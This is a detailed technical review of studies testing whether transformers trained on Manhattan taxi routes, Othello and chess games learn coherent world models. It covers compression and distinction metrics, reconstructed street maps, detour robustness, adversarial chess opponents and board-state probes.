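Lowering the threshold makes compression easier and, eventually, distinction harder. At a threshold of 0.10, a pair fails if a legal move has a probability of 0.12 after one prefix and 0.09 after the other. At one in a million, the model accepts nearly everything it generates after either prefix, so compression precision rises to 0.99. But it also accepts many illegal suffixes, so distinction recall drops to 0.11.

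Vafa and colleagues conclude from these results that every model has an incoherent world model whatever the threshold. No rule in the table gives the random-walk model a perfect score on all three metrics, but how far it falls short varies considerably with the rule. At a threshold of 0.0001, the model passes 79% of compression pairs and has a distinction recall of 0.97, which is much closer to recovery than the main results suggest. The ranking of the taxi models varies less. The random-walk model has the best compression score at all four thresholds and the best distinction recall at all but the lowest.

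Some of the improvement at low thresholds may come from the sampling. The model generates the test suffixes from its own probabilities, so tokens with probabilities just above a very low threshold rarely appear. In thirty continuations of 50 tokens each, a token with a probability of 0.01 at every position would appear about 15 times, while one with a probability of 0.0001 would have only a 14% chance of appearing at all. The model's true boundary includes suffixes with such rare tokens, so the estimate is a looser upper bound when the threshold is low.

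The top-$k$ rule has a different problem, because it accepts the same number of tokens everywhere while the number of legal moves varies between intersections. With $k = 2$, it accepts an illegal token where there is only one legal move and rejects a legal token where there are three, so even a model with exactly the right probabilities would make distinction errors. With $k = 1$, it accepts only the most probable token at each step, and a pair of prefixes can fail because the model gives a different legal route after each one. This inconsistency need not involve any error about the streets. The top-$p$ rule adapts to the number of legal moves and gives results much like those of the probability threshold.

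Under all of these rules, a small difference in probability counts as a complete disagreement whenever the two values fall on opposite sides of the threshold. Balogh and Jelasity call the threshold ad hoc and avoid it by attacking only the model's top prediction. Other methods compare whole probability distributions.

Whatever the threshold, a model can also pass the compression test by treating illegal routes consistently. Beckmann and colleagues saw this while training a smaller model on random walks. After 200 training updates, only 1.8% of the model's generated rides stayed on the street map, yet its compression score was 0.404. The score fell to zero by 1,500 updates. When training ended after 300,000 updates, the score was 0.484, similar to the early one, although 95% of rides now stayed on the map.

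### Legal moves that the data leave out

Good chess games rarely contain terrible moves, and shortest routes don't include pointless detours. A model trained on such data will give these legal moves almost no probability. Both distinction scores may then be low because the data were meant to show good play or shortest routes, even if the model has not confused any states.

We can see which scores this affects by giving the walker in the three-room corridor a destination and adding an end token that is legal only there. Suppose a model accepts every shortest walk and nothing else. When the destination is room 3, it accepts only R followed by the end token for a walker in room 2, and only two Rs followed by the end token for a walker in room 1.

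With suffixes of up to two tokens, the true boundary for what is legal only from room 2 contains L and R-then-end. The model correctly accepts R-then-end from room 2 and rejects it from room 1. But it never accepts L, because no shortest walk from room 2 to room 3 starts by going left. Its recall is therefore 1/2, even though it has made no mistake about either room.

Distinction precision can also fall. When the walker is in room 2, the model accepts R if the destination is room 3 but only L if it is room 1, so the model's boundary between the two cases is R. Both moves are legal in both cases, so precision is 0.

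The model's compression precision is still 1. The shortest walk from room 2 to room 3 doesn't depend on how the walker got to room 2, so the model accepts the same suffixes after every prefix. The next-token test is also unaffected, because every move on a shortest walk is legal. Missing moves therefore cannot directly explain why the taxi model trained on shortest paths has a compression score of only 0.10.

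The training data may indirectly explain some of the low scores. A model trained on shortest routes is tested on prefixes from random walks, few of which are shortest routes, so it has to continue from routes unlike those in its training data. Even a perfect predictor of human games could fail the compression test, because two move orders that reach the same board may be typical of players of different strength, and a weak move could clear the threshold after one order but not the other.

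The training data clearly affect the distinction scores. At the standard threshold, recall was 1.00 for the model trained on random walks, which include pointless turns as well as sensible ones. It was only 0.24 for the model trained on noisy shortest paths, which are the shortest routes once simulated traffic is added. The two models have the same architecture, and the second processed more training tokens in total, so neither size nor the amount of training explains the gap.

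It doesn't follow that the shortest-path models have learned which unused turns are legal. If they gave these turns a low probability but gave illegal turns a much lower one, a lower threshold would separate the two and recall would rise sharply. In the threshold experiments, recall for the shortest-path model rose only from 0.18 to 0.29 as the threshold fell from 0.01 to one in a million. Recall for the noisy version never exceeded 0.34. At the thresholds tested, the models' outputs do not reliably separate legal but unwise turns from illegal ones. Training never rewarded the models for making this distinction, which explains why their outputs lack it.

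Balogh and Jelasity remove the ambiguity by changing the training target for some of their chess models. The new target gives equal probability to every square with a movable piece and then, once the model has a starting square, to every legal ending square for that piece. If a model trained this way still rejects a legal move, the players' preferences can't explain the error. But this training supplies the legal moves, so the model no longer has to infer them from the games alone.

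## Testing models of Manhattan taxi routes

Engineers normally build a navigation tool by surveying every street and running a search algorithm on the resulting map. Vafa and colleagues consider instead training a sequence model on turn-by-turn directions from many trips, which could provide both the map and the route planner without a survey. They tried this on Manhattan, where they could compare the result with the real streets.

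### The streets and the training routes

The street graph has 9,846 segments, all one-way, so a two-way street counts as two segments. Each segment has one of eight compass labels: N, NE, E, SE, S, SW, W or NW. No intersection has two exits with the same label, so the current intersection and the next move determine where the taxi goes. If a turn is legal only for drivers arriving from one side, the graph splits the real intersection into several, so that the legal moves at each one never depend on how the taxi arrived.

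The taxi records come from the New York City Taxi & Limousine Commission and cover January to March 2014. They give the coordinates of each pickup and drop-off but not the streets driven in between. Vafa and colleagues therefore had to construct the routes themselves, and they did so in three ways:

- For shortest paths, they matched each pickup and drop-off to the nearest intersection and computed the shortest route by distance.
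- For noisy shortest paths, they imitated traffic by adding a random amount to the length of every street, equal on average to the length itself. They drew 50 such sets of lengths and computed the shortest routes under each.
- For random walks, they picked a starting intersection and a length at random, then chose a random exit at every step. The destination is wherever the walk ends.

The well-known impossible map came from a model trained on the random walks, which use no taxi records.

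| Training routes | Sequences | Tokens | Layers | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 2.9 million | 120 million | 12 | 89.3 million |
| Noisy shortest paths | 31 million | 1.7 billion | 48 | 1.5 billion |
| Random walks | 91 million | 4.7 billion | 48 | 1.5 billion |

All the models use the GPT-2 architecture and started from random weights. Vafa and colleagues trained a small and a large network on each dataset and analysed the one that predicted held-out routes better. This was the small network for shortest paths and the large one for the other two datasets. The random-walk model went through its data only once, but the walks pass along each street segment about 450,000 times on average.

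### Finding routes

Vafa and colleagues then tested each model on origin-destination pairs absent from its training data, using greedy decoding. Between 96% and 99% of the routes were valid. The shortest-path model found the true shortest path 97% of the time, and 94% of the noisy model's routes were shortest under one of the 50 simulated traffic patterns.

The shortest-path model cannot have done this by recalling whole routes, because its training data cover only about 14% of possible origin-destination pairs, and the test pairs are not among them. It could still have relied on pieces of remembered routes. Every stretch of a shortest path is itself a shortest path, so a training route of 40 moves also contains the shortest route between hundreds of other pairs of intersections.

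### The scores

The next table gives the main results, at the standard acceptance threshold of 0.01. The standard errors are at most 0.02.

| Model | Next-token test | State probe | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Noisy shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
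| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| True street map | 1.00 | – | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The next-token test doesn't distinguish the three trained models, because their scores all round to 100%, although none is perfect. A random guess among the eight directions would be legal only about 27% of the time at an average intersection, so chance doesn't explain these scores. On the probe test, the random-walk model scores modestly higher than the other two.

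The random-walk model is nearly perfect on the distinction test, while the other two miss at least three quarters of the suffixes that separate a pair of states. About two thirds of the suffixes they do treat as separating the states are wrong. Some of these errors involve legal moves that shortest routes never use, as in the corridor with a destination.

Even the random-walk model fails the compression test on half of all states, although its training data contain every kind of detour and loop.

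Vafa and colleagues found that the shortest-path model's compression precision is lower at intersections where more two-way streets meet. They don't explain why, but U-turns may contribute. Suppose the destination lies to the north and the best way there is a two-way street. A taxi arriving from the west can turn onto it, but a taxi that has just come south along that street would have to turn back, which no shortest path does. A model trained on shortest paths may therefore accept N after one prefix and reject it after the other, although the state is the same. More two-way streets create more chances for this error, but they also give the intersection more exits, and so more suffixes on which the model can be inconsistent. The correlation can't separate these two explanations.

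### Drawing the implied map

Vafa and colleagues tried to draw the street map implied by each model's routes, because a score of 0.50 doesn't show what the errors look like. They chose 6,400 random pairs of origin and destination, had the model generate a route for each, and looked for a set of streets on which those routes would be possible.

The algorithm begins with all 4,580 intersections in their real positions and no streets. It has two limits, one on the number of exits per intersection and one on the length of a street. It then takes the routes one by one and traces each from its origin:

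1. If the map drawn so far has a street leaving the current intersection in the direction of the next move, follow it.
2. If it doesn't, and the intersection already has the maximum number of exits, give up on this route.
3. If there is room and the real Manhattan has a street in that direction, add the real street and follow it.
4. If the real Manhattan has no such street, invent one. Consider every intersection within the length limit as its far end, and choose the one from which the route can continue for the most moves before it fails or needs another invented street.
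5. At the end token, check that the route has arrived at its stated destination. If it hasn't, count it as a failure.

The procedure favours the model because it adds a nonexistent street to the drawn map only when a route includes a move that is illegal on the real map.

The random-walk model's routes produced a map with many invented streets, which cause its impossible orientations and flyovers. One street labelled NW, for instance, runs east. Vafa and colleagues tried limits of four and eight exits per intersection and of half a mile and one mile per street, and the maps were incoherent for all three models at every setting.

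The fourth step of the algorithm partly explains the impossible directions. Suppose a taxi is at an intersection with no eastward exit and the model's next moves are E, N, N, W. The algorithm looks for a nearby intersection from which N, N, W is possible. If it finds one to the south-west, it draws a street that runs south-west but is labeled E, because it doesn't check that a new street's direction matches its label. The illegal move is the model's error, but the street's direction also depends on which intersection the algorithm chose.

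Even with invented streets, the algorithm could not fit all the routes. These are the numbers that failed, out of 6,400:

| Limits | Shortest paths | Noisy shortest paths | Random walks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 exits, half a mile | 1,513 | 2,213 | 1,987 |
| 8 exits, half a mile | 1,435 | 1,869 | 1,491 |
| 4 exits, one mile | 1,334 | 1,935 | 1,905 |
| 8 exits, one mile | 1,174 | 1,702 | 1,323 |

Some routes are incompatible with each other on any map of this kind. If a model gives the single move E as the complete route from one origin to two different destinations, the routes can't both be right unless the origin has two eastward exits. Other failures come from the procedure. The map in the paper's main figure uses limits of four exits and half a mile. At that setting, 31% of the random-walk model's routes failed, but only about 20% were invalid on the real map, so some valid routes must have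 failed too. Under the published algorithm, this can happen only when invented streets have already used up the exits at an intersection on the valid route, which keeps real streets off the map. With a limit of eight exits, one for each direction, there is always room, and failures fell from 1,987 to 1,491.

### The control with corrupted routes

Vafa and colleagues also tested whether any model with a few errors would produce a messy map. They took valid routes and corrupted a share of them by replacing the label of a move with a random one. The share matched the model's own rate of invalid routes: 20% for random walks, 25% for shortest paths and 35% for noisy shortest paths. They then ran the same algorithm. For the random-walk model, the corrupted routes gave a map much closer to the real Manhattan than the model's own routes did.

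This rules out the explanation that the model has the right map but occasionally outputs the wrong direction. It also shows that the algorithm doesn't produce a tangled map from every kind of error.

The control doesn't rule out a model that has the right map but loses its place on it, because the two kinds of error affect the rest of the route differently. Suppose a taxi goes north from intersection A to intersection B, and the control changes the N to an E. All the later moves still start from B. When the algorithm invents an eastward street from A, B is a strong candidate for the far end because the rest of the route is legal from there. The invented street will therefore usually join two real neighbours, and only its label will be wrong.

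Suppose that a model with a perfect map generates moves at A as if the taxi were at an intersection C half a mile away. The move E may be legal at C and illegal at A, and the moves after it may continue from the intersection east of C. The algorithm will then tend to draw a long street from A to somewhere near C. A few such errors would produce the long false streets in the published map, and the control contains nothing like them.

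Beckmann and colleagues argue that a map drawn from a model's outputs cannot show whether the model has the wrong map or has a correct one but fails to locate the taxi on it. They later found a largely faithful map in the activations of the random-walk model.

The control also matches the model's errors only roughly. It has the same share of invalid routes, but a route can be invalid without an illegal move if it ends in the wrong place. When Beckmann and colleagues repeated the sampling, the random-walk model reached its destination on 81% of pairs and made an illegal move on 8.5%. If the original routes were similar, more than half of the model's invalid routes contained no illegal move, while every corrupted route in the control contained a wrong label. In that case, the model's map looked worse than the control's even though fewer of its routes had left the streets. However, a single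 route from the model may contain several illegal moves in a row.

The choice of destinations matters too. A random walk keeps doubling back, so even a long one tends to end near its start. Beckmann and colleagues found that the median training ride begins 9 moves from its destination, compared with 32 moves for the random pairs used to draw the map. The three models produced valid routes for over 95% of pairs drawn as in training, but for only 65% to 80% of the random pairs.

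Vafa and colleagues checked whether this explains the result by redrawing the maps from pairs that resemble the training data. The maps were still incoherent, but they were drawn from 50,000 routes instead of 6,400. Because the algorithm never removes a false street, a map drawn from more routes accumulates more of them even if the error rate stays the same. The new maps show that errors of the same kind occur on ordinary trips, but they are poor evidence of how common those errors are.

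### Detours

An odd-looking map would matter little if the model still gave good directions, so Vafa and colleagues tested the models with detours. They gave each model an origin and a destination and decoded greedily, but at every move, with a fixed probability, they replaced the model's choice with another legal move. The replacement was either chosen at random (a random detour) or the legal move the model ranked lowest (an adversarial detour). They allowed only detours that left the destination within reach in a route of under 100 moves, so a model with the right map could always recover.

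The table shows the share of routes that were valid at each detour rate.

| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 50% | 75% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.03 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Random | Random walks | 0.99 | 0.99 | 1.00 | 0.97 | 0.74 |
| Adversarial | Shortest paths | 0.99 | 0.66 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
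| Adversarial | Noisy shortest paths | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.00 |
| Adversarial | Random walks | 0.99 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.93 | 0.51 |

The standard errors, up to 0.05, imply about 100 routes per cell. Small differences, such as the noisy model's apparently better result with adversarial detours at 1%, therefore mean little.

The collapse of the shortest-path model is worse than it looks. Replacing 1% of moves sounds mild, and it leaves most routes untouched. The shortest paths in the training data average about 38 moves, so the share of such routes with at least one replaced move is about

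$$1 - 0.99^{38} \approx 32\%.$$

The share of invalid routes was 31% with random detours and 34% with adversarial ones. These figures give only a rough estimate of a detour's effect, because a random replacement sometimes matches the move the model had chosen. Still, they suggest that a single unexpected turn nearly always made a route invalid.

The same model would probably have succeeded if the experimenter had started a new trip from the intersection where the detour left the taxi, since it produces valid routes 99% of the time when given only an origin and a destination. The state is the same in both cases, because only the current intersection and the destination matter. But the prefixes differ, and after a detour the prefix is no longer a shortest path, the only kind of route in this model's training data. The compression test is designed to detect this inconsistency, which here leads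 the model to produce invalid routes.

Detours are not unusual for the random-walk model, because its training routes consist of random legal moves. It stayed at 99% or above with detours on one move in ten, and above 90% with detours on half of all moves. Problems began when 75% of moves were detours. At that rate the adversary controls most of the trip, and in the rides that Beckmann and colleagues generated this way, the taxi was a median of about 30 moves from its destination after 60 moves.

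The 0.51 for that condition may be somewhat low. With 10,000 pairs and the same rule, Beckmann and colleagues found that the random-walk model stopped at its destination on 63.6% of rides, made an illegal move on 25.6%, and stopped in the wrong place on 10.7%. They also ran the original benchmark code on 1,000 cases and got 63.1%. A smaller model that others had trained for longer on the same walks reached 77.5%. The two shortest-path models did as badly as before, at 0.0% and 0.2%.

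### How the detour result was retold

In both the earlier and final versions of the paper, this experiment replaced 1% of the moves and did not close any streets, but most people who have heard of it know it as a test of street closures. In MIT's press release *Despite its impressive output, generative AI doesn’t have a coherent understanding* (2024), Vafa says that closing 1% of the streets cut accuracy from nearly 100% to 67%. Quanta Magazine also wrote of randomly blocking 1% of the streets. The 67% figure matches the shortest-path model's result for random detours in the earlier version, *Evaluating the World Model Implicit* (2024). The final version gives 69%.

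This difference makes the actual experiment better evidence against the model than the popular version would be. If someone closed 1% of the streets, about 98 segments, without giving the model this information, a model with a perfect map of the old streets would run into a closure on roughly a third of 38-move trips, by the same calculation as before. A fall to 67% would therefore be expected even with a perfect map. In the actual test, the streets stay the same and the replaced move becomes part of the prefix, so the model has all the information it needs.

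The popular version also combines results from different models. The map in the paper's main figure comes from the random-walk model, whose routes were still 99% valid when 1% of the moves were replaced. The sharp drop in valid routes at 1% occurred in the models trained on shortest paths, whose maps are also incoherent.

### The conclusion that Vafa and colleagues draw

Vafa and colleagues conclude that their models are "very far from recovering the true street map of New York City". They say a model can plan routes impressively even if its world model is incoherent, but the incoherence makes it fragile when the task changes slightly. It would also be a problem, they add, for scientists who hope to learn something new about a domain from a trained model. The shortcut they began with has this problem, since nobody could use these maps to drive.

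They also treat the detour results as support for their two tests, because the model with the best compression and distinction scores handles detours best. The rankings do match, but they cover only three models, two of which score almost alike. The random-walk model is also the only one trained on routes full of unplanned turns, which could account for both its better scores and its robustness. And its compression score predicts little about how it handles moderate detours. It fails the compression test on half of all states, yet it still completes 97% of its routes when half of its moves are replaced at random.

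The shortest-path models are clearly fragile, since they failed after almost any departure from the expected route. The evidence is weaker for the random-walk model. It makes illegal moves on long trips and under heavy interference, and the continuations it accepts depend on the route taken as well as on the state, so it has not recovered the street map by the behavioural definition. But neither the drawn maps nor the detours can show whether the map inside the network is wrong.

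## Testing models of Othello and chess

Vafa and colleagues also ran their tests on two Othello networks that Li and colleagues had trained, one on championship games and the other on synthetic games in which both players make random legal moves. Othello has no destinations, so the state is just the board and the player whose turn it is.

### Two ways to reach the same board

The compression test needs boards that more than one sequence of moves can produce. In the notation of Li and colleagues, the letter gives the row and the number gives the column. Suppose Black opens with C5, White replies with C6 and Black then plays D6. If Black swaps its two moves, the result is the same board, with five black discs and two white ones. Vafa and colleagues take pairs of sequences like these from their 1,000 simulated games.

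The distinction test compares two different boards from games of the same length, because otherwise a model could tell many boards apart just by counting moves. The test estimates the true boundary by playing 30 random legal games to the end from one board and checking where each becomes illegal from the other.

These are the scores, from 1,000 samples of each test:

| Model | Compression precision | Distinction precision | Distinction recall |
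|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained network | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.14 |
| Championship games | 0.00 | 0.65 | 0.27 |
| Synthetic games | 0.98 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The synthetic model comes close to full recovery. The 30 continuations sampled from an early board contain about 1,500 moves. If rejections were independent, a pass rate of 98% would imply only one rejection in roughly 75,000 moves. The training data make this easier, because random play spreads probability evenly across the legal moves, so few of them fall near the threshold of 0.01.

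The championship model does no better than an untrained network on compression, and its recall of 0.27 is less than twice the untrained network's 0.14. The untrained network has some recall because it spreads its probability over 60 tokens, giving each about 0.017 on average, so small random differences determine which tokens exceed the threshold.

Expert players avoid bad moves, which lowers recall for the same reason as in the taxi models trained on shortest routes. The test boards also come from random games, which are very different from championship play. The low scores could therefore reflect the players' preferences, the unfamiliar positions or an incoherent model of the board.

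The detour test removes the first of these explanations, because it checks only whether the model's own top moves are legal after a program has replaced some of them with other legal moves. The table gives the share of games that stayed valid, with standard errors of up to 0.05:

| Detours | Model | 0% | 1% | 10% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | Championship | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.01 |
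| Random | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Least likely move | Championship | 1.00 | 0.70 | 0.01 | 0.01 | 0.00 |
| Least likely move | Synthetic | 1.00 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.96 | 0.97 |

The synthetic model's performance hardly changes even when the program replaces half of its moves, while the championship model almost always fails when the program replaces 10%. At a replacement rate of 1%, about 45% of 60-move games contain at least one replaced move, and the championship model fails in 30% to 34% of its games. It therefore fails in roughly two thirds to three quarters of the games that contain a replaced move.

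The championship model's perfect score without detours is surprising, because its top prediction is illegal 5.17% of the time on unseen championship games. If errors occurred independently at that rate, only about 4% of 60-move games would be legal throughout. Greedy decoding probably explains the difference. It always picks the move the model rates most likely, which keeps the game close to the training data, and it always produces the same game from a given opening. The perfect score may therefore come from very few distinct games.

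The Othello results don't show whether random games teach the rules better than expert games, because the two training sets also differed in size. After Li and colleagues set aside a fifth of the championship games for validation, only about 112,000 were left for training, compared with 20 million synthetic games.

### An opponent that looks for illegal replies

Balogh and Jelasity trained chess models on random and non-random datasets of several sizes, including one random and one human dataset of equal size. They also tested the models more aggressively by having them play chess against an adversary, a program that makes only legal moves. The model chooses its moves by greedy decoding. The test measures soundness directly, because the adversary succeeds if the model replies with an illegal move or predicts the end of a game that isn't over.

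They compare five ways of choosing the adversary's move:

- The illegal move oracle tries each legal move, computes the model's probabilities for the possible replies, and chooses the move after which an illegal reply has the highest probability.
- The board state oracle applies a state probe after each legal move and chooses the move after which the probe makes the most errors about the board.
- The adversarial detour, taken from Vafa and colleagues, is the legal move that the model considers least likely.
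- The random adversary chooses any legal move with equal probability.
- The mildest adversary plays the legal move that the model considers most likely.

If $s$ is the game so far, the illegal move oracle chooses

$$a^* = \arg\max_{a \text{ legal after } s}\ \max_{b \text{ illegal after } sa} m(b \mid sa),$$

where $a$ is the adversary's move and $b$ a possible reply. In a variant that Balogh and Jelasity call adaptive, the oracle maximises the total probability of all illegal replies instead of the probability of a single one. Looking ahead makes the oracle 10 to 20 times as expensive to run as attacks that query the model once per move.

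### The 24 models

There are six datasets. Three contain random games (500,000, 2 million and 10 million). The other three are 500,000 human games from a collection called Millionbase, about 8 million games played by the chess engine Stockfish, and about 16 million human games from the website Lichess.

Balogh and Jelasity trained four models on each dataset, all with the GPT-2 architecture and 86 million parameters. The first learned by ordinary next-token prediction. The second learned the distribution target, which gives equal probability to every legal next token. The other two used the same two targets but also trained a linear board probe together with the network, to try to improve the network's representation of the board.

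Each adversary played 1,000 games against each model, starting from 1,000 different ten-move openings taken from that model's training data. (A move here means one player's turn.) The table shows how often the models chose legal moves in unseen games and how often the adaptive oracle succeeded against them, for the models trained without a joint probe:

| Training games | Next-token: legal moves | Next-token: attack success | Distribution: legal moves | Distribution: attack success |
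|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random, 500,000 | 96.34% | 100% | 95.39% | 100% |
| Random, 2 million | 99.14% | 99.9% | 98.62% | 99.9% |
| Random, 10 million | 99.86% | 99.4% | 99.85% | 96.7% |
| Human, 500,000 | 96.40% | 100% | 96.71% | 100% |
| Stockfish, 8 million | 99.77% | 64.4% | 99.91% | 98.5% |
| Human, 16 million | 99.85% | 48.1% | 99.98% | 95.1% |

The model with the highest legal-move rate, 99.98%, lost to the adaptive oracle in 95% of games. The first rate is per move and the second is per game, but a model that made 70 replies per game, each with an independent 0.02% chance of being illegal, would still fail in only about 1.4% of games. This model failed in 91% of games even against random moves, mostly for a reason related to the length of the games.

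### Weak and strong adversaries

These are the success rates of the five adversaries against three of the next-token models:

| Adversary's move | Random, 500,000 | Random, 10 million | Human, 16 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable illegal reply | 100% | 97% | 39% |
| Most errors by the board probe | 89% | 54% | 6% |
| Least likely | 95% | 52% | 7% |
| Random | 95% | 67% | 11% |
| Most likely | 42% | 17% | 29% |

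The illegal move oracle was the strongest of the five against all 24 models, usually by a wide margin. Playing the least likely move worked about as well as playing at random, and somewhat worse against the two models with large datasets in the table. Balogh and Jelasity suggest that most improbable moves are essentially random to the model. The oracle searches directly for positions where the model makes mistakes, but an improbable move need not lead to one, so a model that passes the detour test can still be easy to break.

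This weakness depends on the decoding method. When Balogh and Jelasity sampled each token from the model's four most probable ones, the adversary that played the least likely move succeeded in 94% of games against the model trained on 10 million random games, close to the oracle's 96%. Sampling sometimes selects an illegal move that greedy decoding would avoid, which gives even a crude adversary more chances to succeed.

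Balogh and Jelasity also had each model play both sides. The next-token model trained on Lichess games failed in 43% of these games, slightly more than against the ordinary illegal move oracle. The higher rate doesn't make self-play a stronger attack, because the model has to produce twice as many moves and an error by either side counts. But it does show that the model can fail without any hostile moves.

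### What an illegal reply proves

One legal game after which a model's top prediction is an illegal move proves that the model is unsound under greedy decoding. The proof holds however the adversary found the game, and anyone who knows the rules can check it. All 24 models failed in this way, so none of them is sound.

The reverse doesn't follow. An adversary that fails in 1,000 games has examined a tiny part of all possible chess games, and even the illegal move oracle can miss an error one move ahead. Suppose that after one of its possible moves, the model would give an illegal reply a probability of 45% and a legal reply 50%. After another, it would give an illegal reply 30% and no legal reply more than 25%. The oracle chooses the first move because 45% is higher, and the model replies legally. The second move would have produced an illegal reply at once. (The example treats each reply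 as a single token.)

Soundness is also a strict standard. A model that makes one illegal move in a billion games is just as unsound as one that makes an illegal move in every game. The failure rate distinguishes these models, but it depends on the adversary and on how long the games last.

The next-token model trained on Lichess games has a low failure rate partly because it wins quickly, which leaves less time for mistakes. Against random moves, its games lasted an average of 50 moves after the opening, and only 11% ended in a failure. Most of the others must have ended under the rules of chess, probably because a model trained on real games soon checkmates an opponent that plays at random. The distribution model trained on Lichess games learned to treat good and bad legal moves alike. Its games against the same opponent lasted 132 moves on average, and 91% ended in a failure.

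Some failures also deserve less weight than others. About 70% of the Lichess games end before the rules require it, because a player resigns, the players agree to a draw or time runs out. A model trained on these games may predict an ending where a human would resign. The test counts this as an error, but it is poor evidence that the model has lost track of the board. When the adversary played the most likely moves against the Lichess next-token model, such false endings occurred in 21% of games and illegal moves in only 3%.

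The random games contain no early endings, so a false ending by a model trained on them is a mistake about the position or the rules. When the illegal move oracle played against the next-token model trained on 10 million random games, the model produced false endings in 50% of games and illegal moves in 45%.

Balogh and Jelasity also sorted the illegal moves by type. If a model tries to move a piece from an empty square, or to move an opponent's piece, it clearly has the board wrong. But the most common errors included choosing a piece that cannot move, for instance because other pieces block it, and breaking more complex rules such as those for castling. A model could make these errors because it has either the board or the rules wrong.

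### The amount and kind of training data

Models trained on more data withstood attacks for longer. Games between the ordinary illegal move oracle and next-token models trained on random games lasted an average of 21 moves after the opening with 500,000 training games, 28 with 2 million and 52 with 10 million. With the distribution target, the averages were 19, 35 and 81. The attack success rate alone doesn't reflect most of this improvement because it stayed close to 100% throughout.

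The two datasets of 500,000 games allow a direct comparison of random and human play. The next-token models trained on them had almost the same legal-move rate, and both failed every time against the adaptive oracle. Against random moves, the human-game model failed in 82% of games, compared with 95% for the random-game model. At this size, then, human games were no worse than random ones for soundness. The championship Othello model was trained on even fewer games, which probably explains part of its failure.

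With larger datasets, the next-token models trained on human and engine games look considerably sounder than those trained on random games. This seems to contradict the Othello scores because the tests measure different things. The adversarial test checks only a model's top prediction, so it doesn't penalise the model for leaving out legal moves.

Balogh and Jelasity also compared the tokens that the models accept at a threshold of 0.01 with the legal tokens. On this measure, models trained on random games came closer to the rules than next-token models trained on human or engine games. The distribution target, which supplies the missing legal options, narrowed the difference.

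### Random openings

The apparent soundness of the Lichess models might depend on familiar positions. To test this, Balogh and Jelasity replaced the openings from the training data with random legal ones that the training data did not contain. The success rates against the next-token model are as follows:

| Adversary's move | Familiar opening | 20 random moves | 40 random moves | 60 random moves |
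|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most probable illegal reply | 39% | 67% | 79% | 86% |
| Most errors by the board probe | 6% | 8% | 15% | 25% |
| Least likely | 7% | 17% | 27% | 37% |
| Random | 11% | 24% | 36% | 50% |
| Most likely | 29% | 20% | 24% | 35% |

The model failed more often as the opening contained more random moves, except against the most-likely-move adversary, whose success rate fell at first. Many of that adversary's successes from familiar openings were false endings, and random openings may lead to fewer positions that resemble those where humans resign.

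Balogh and Jelasity conclude that the model hasn't captured the abstract rules of chess, which are the same after any opening. The rise in the failure rate is too large to be chance, but the model may still have learned something general. After 60 random moves, it got through half of its games against a random opponent without failing. Longer openings also leave less of the game in which to fail, so the failure rates for openings of different lengths are not strictly comparable.

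Walker and Lyons (2026), in *CHESS-WORLD-MODEL*, found a similar contrast after controlling for game length. They trained networks on 10 million human games to output the exact state after every move, including the piece on each square, the castling rights and the move counters. They tested them on unseen human games and on random legal games cut to the same lengths. Performance on human games had largely levelled off at about 18 million parameters, but on random games architectures still differed at about 43 million, the largest size tested. These networks received the true state as a training target, so the difficulty with random games is not limited to models that have to infer the board from moves alone.

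*Out-of-distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers* (2025) gives a more favourable account of how such models learn. It reports that a chess model first learned to move only its own pieces, and interprets this as a sign that the model learns the game in reusable parts. This is compatible with the attacks, since a model can apply the rule about its own pieces in almost any position and still mishandle a pinned piece or a check in an unusual one.

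### Games longer than the training games

Many of the models also broke down suddenly once a game passed 150 moves, the maximum length in the training data. The breakdown was clearest in models trained on large datasets with the distribution target, and it explains most of the failures of the model that chose legal moves 99.98% of the time. That model did not favor good moves, so its games were long and most of them reached the limit.

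Balogh and Jelasity take the breakdown as a sign that the models have no abstract representation of the board that is independent of sequence length. A simpler explanation is the way GPT-2 encodes position. It learns a separate vector for each position in a sequence and adds it to the token there, but the vectors for positions that never occur in training are not fitted to the task. A network could track the board perfectly for 150 moves and still fail when it receives one of these vectors.

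A second set of 24 models supports this explanation. They use the LLaMA architecture, which encodes the relative distance between tokens instead of learning a vector for each position. Some, especially those trained with the distribution target, kept choosing legal moves after move 150, although many still became less reliable around that point. The LLaMA models were otherwise less sound than the GPT-2 models, and most of their errors came before move 150. The illegal move oracle succeeded against the LLaMA next-token model trained on Lichess games 66% of the time, compared with 39% for its GPT-2 counterpart. So the failures in shorter games don't depend on how GPT-2 encodes token positions.

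### The board that a probe reads

If a model predicts moves using the board state that a probe decodes, then it should also make errors in positions where the probe is wrong. The board state oracle is an adversary that plays toward such positions. It made the probes less accurate than in ordinary games, but it was one of the weaker adversaries at causing model errors, and sometimes weaker than playing the most likely move.

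Balogh and Jelasity then looked at the illegal moves that this adversary produced. If a model plays legally on a misread board, its illegal moves should be legal on the board that the probe decodes. For the next-token model trained on Lichess games, only 19% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board. The other 81% were illegal on both boards, so the errors in the decoded board cannot explain them. In models trained on 500,000 games, between 26% and 58% of the illegal moves were legal on the decoded board.

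Training the probe jointly with the Lichess next-token model raised its accuracy on squares that contain a piece, or that the probe thinks contain one, from 92% to 99.99%. Accuracy over all squares was already 97% without joint training, but that figure is inflated because much of the board is empty late in the game. Although joint training made the board almost perfectly readable from the activations, the success rate of the illegal move oracle fell only from 39% to 35%, and it didn't fall at all for the model trained on 10 million random games.

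Finally, Balogh and Jelasity compared the direction in which changing the activations would improve next-token prediction with the direction that would improve the probe's reading. The two directions were almost at right angles in every model, including those with joint probes. Balogh and Jelasity infer that the two tasks use independent parts of the representation, and that the extracted board plays no causal role in the predictions of most models.

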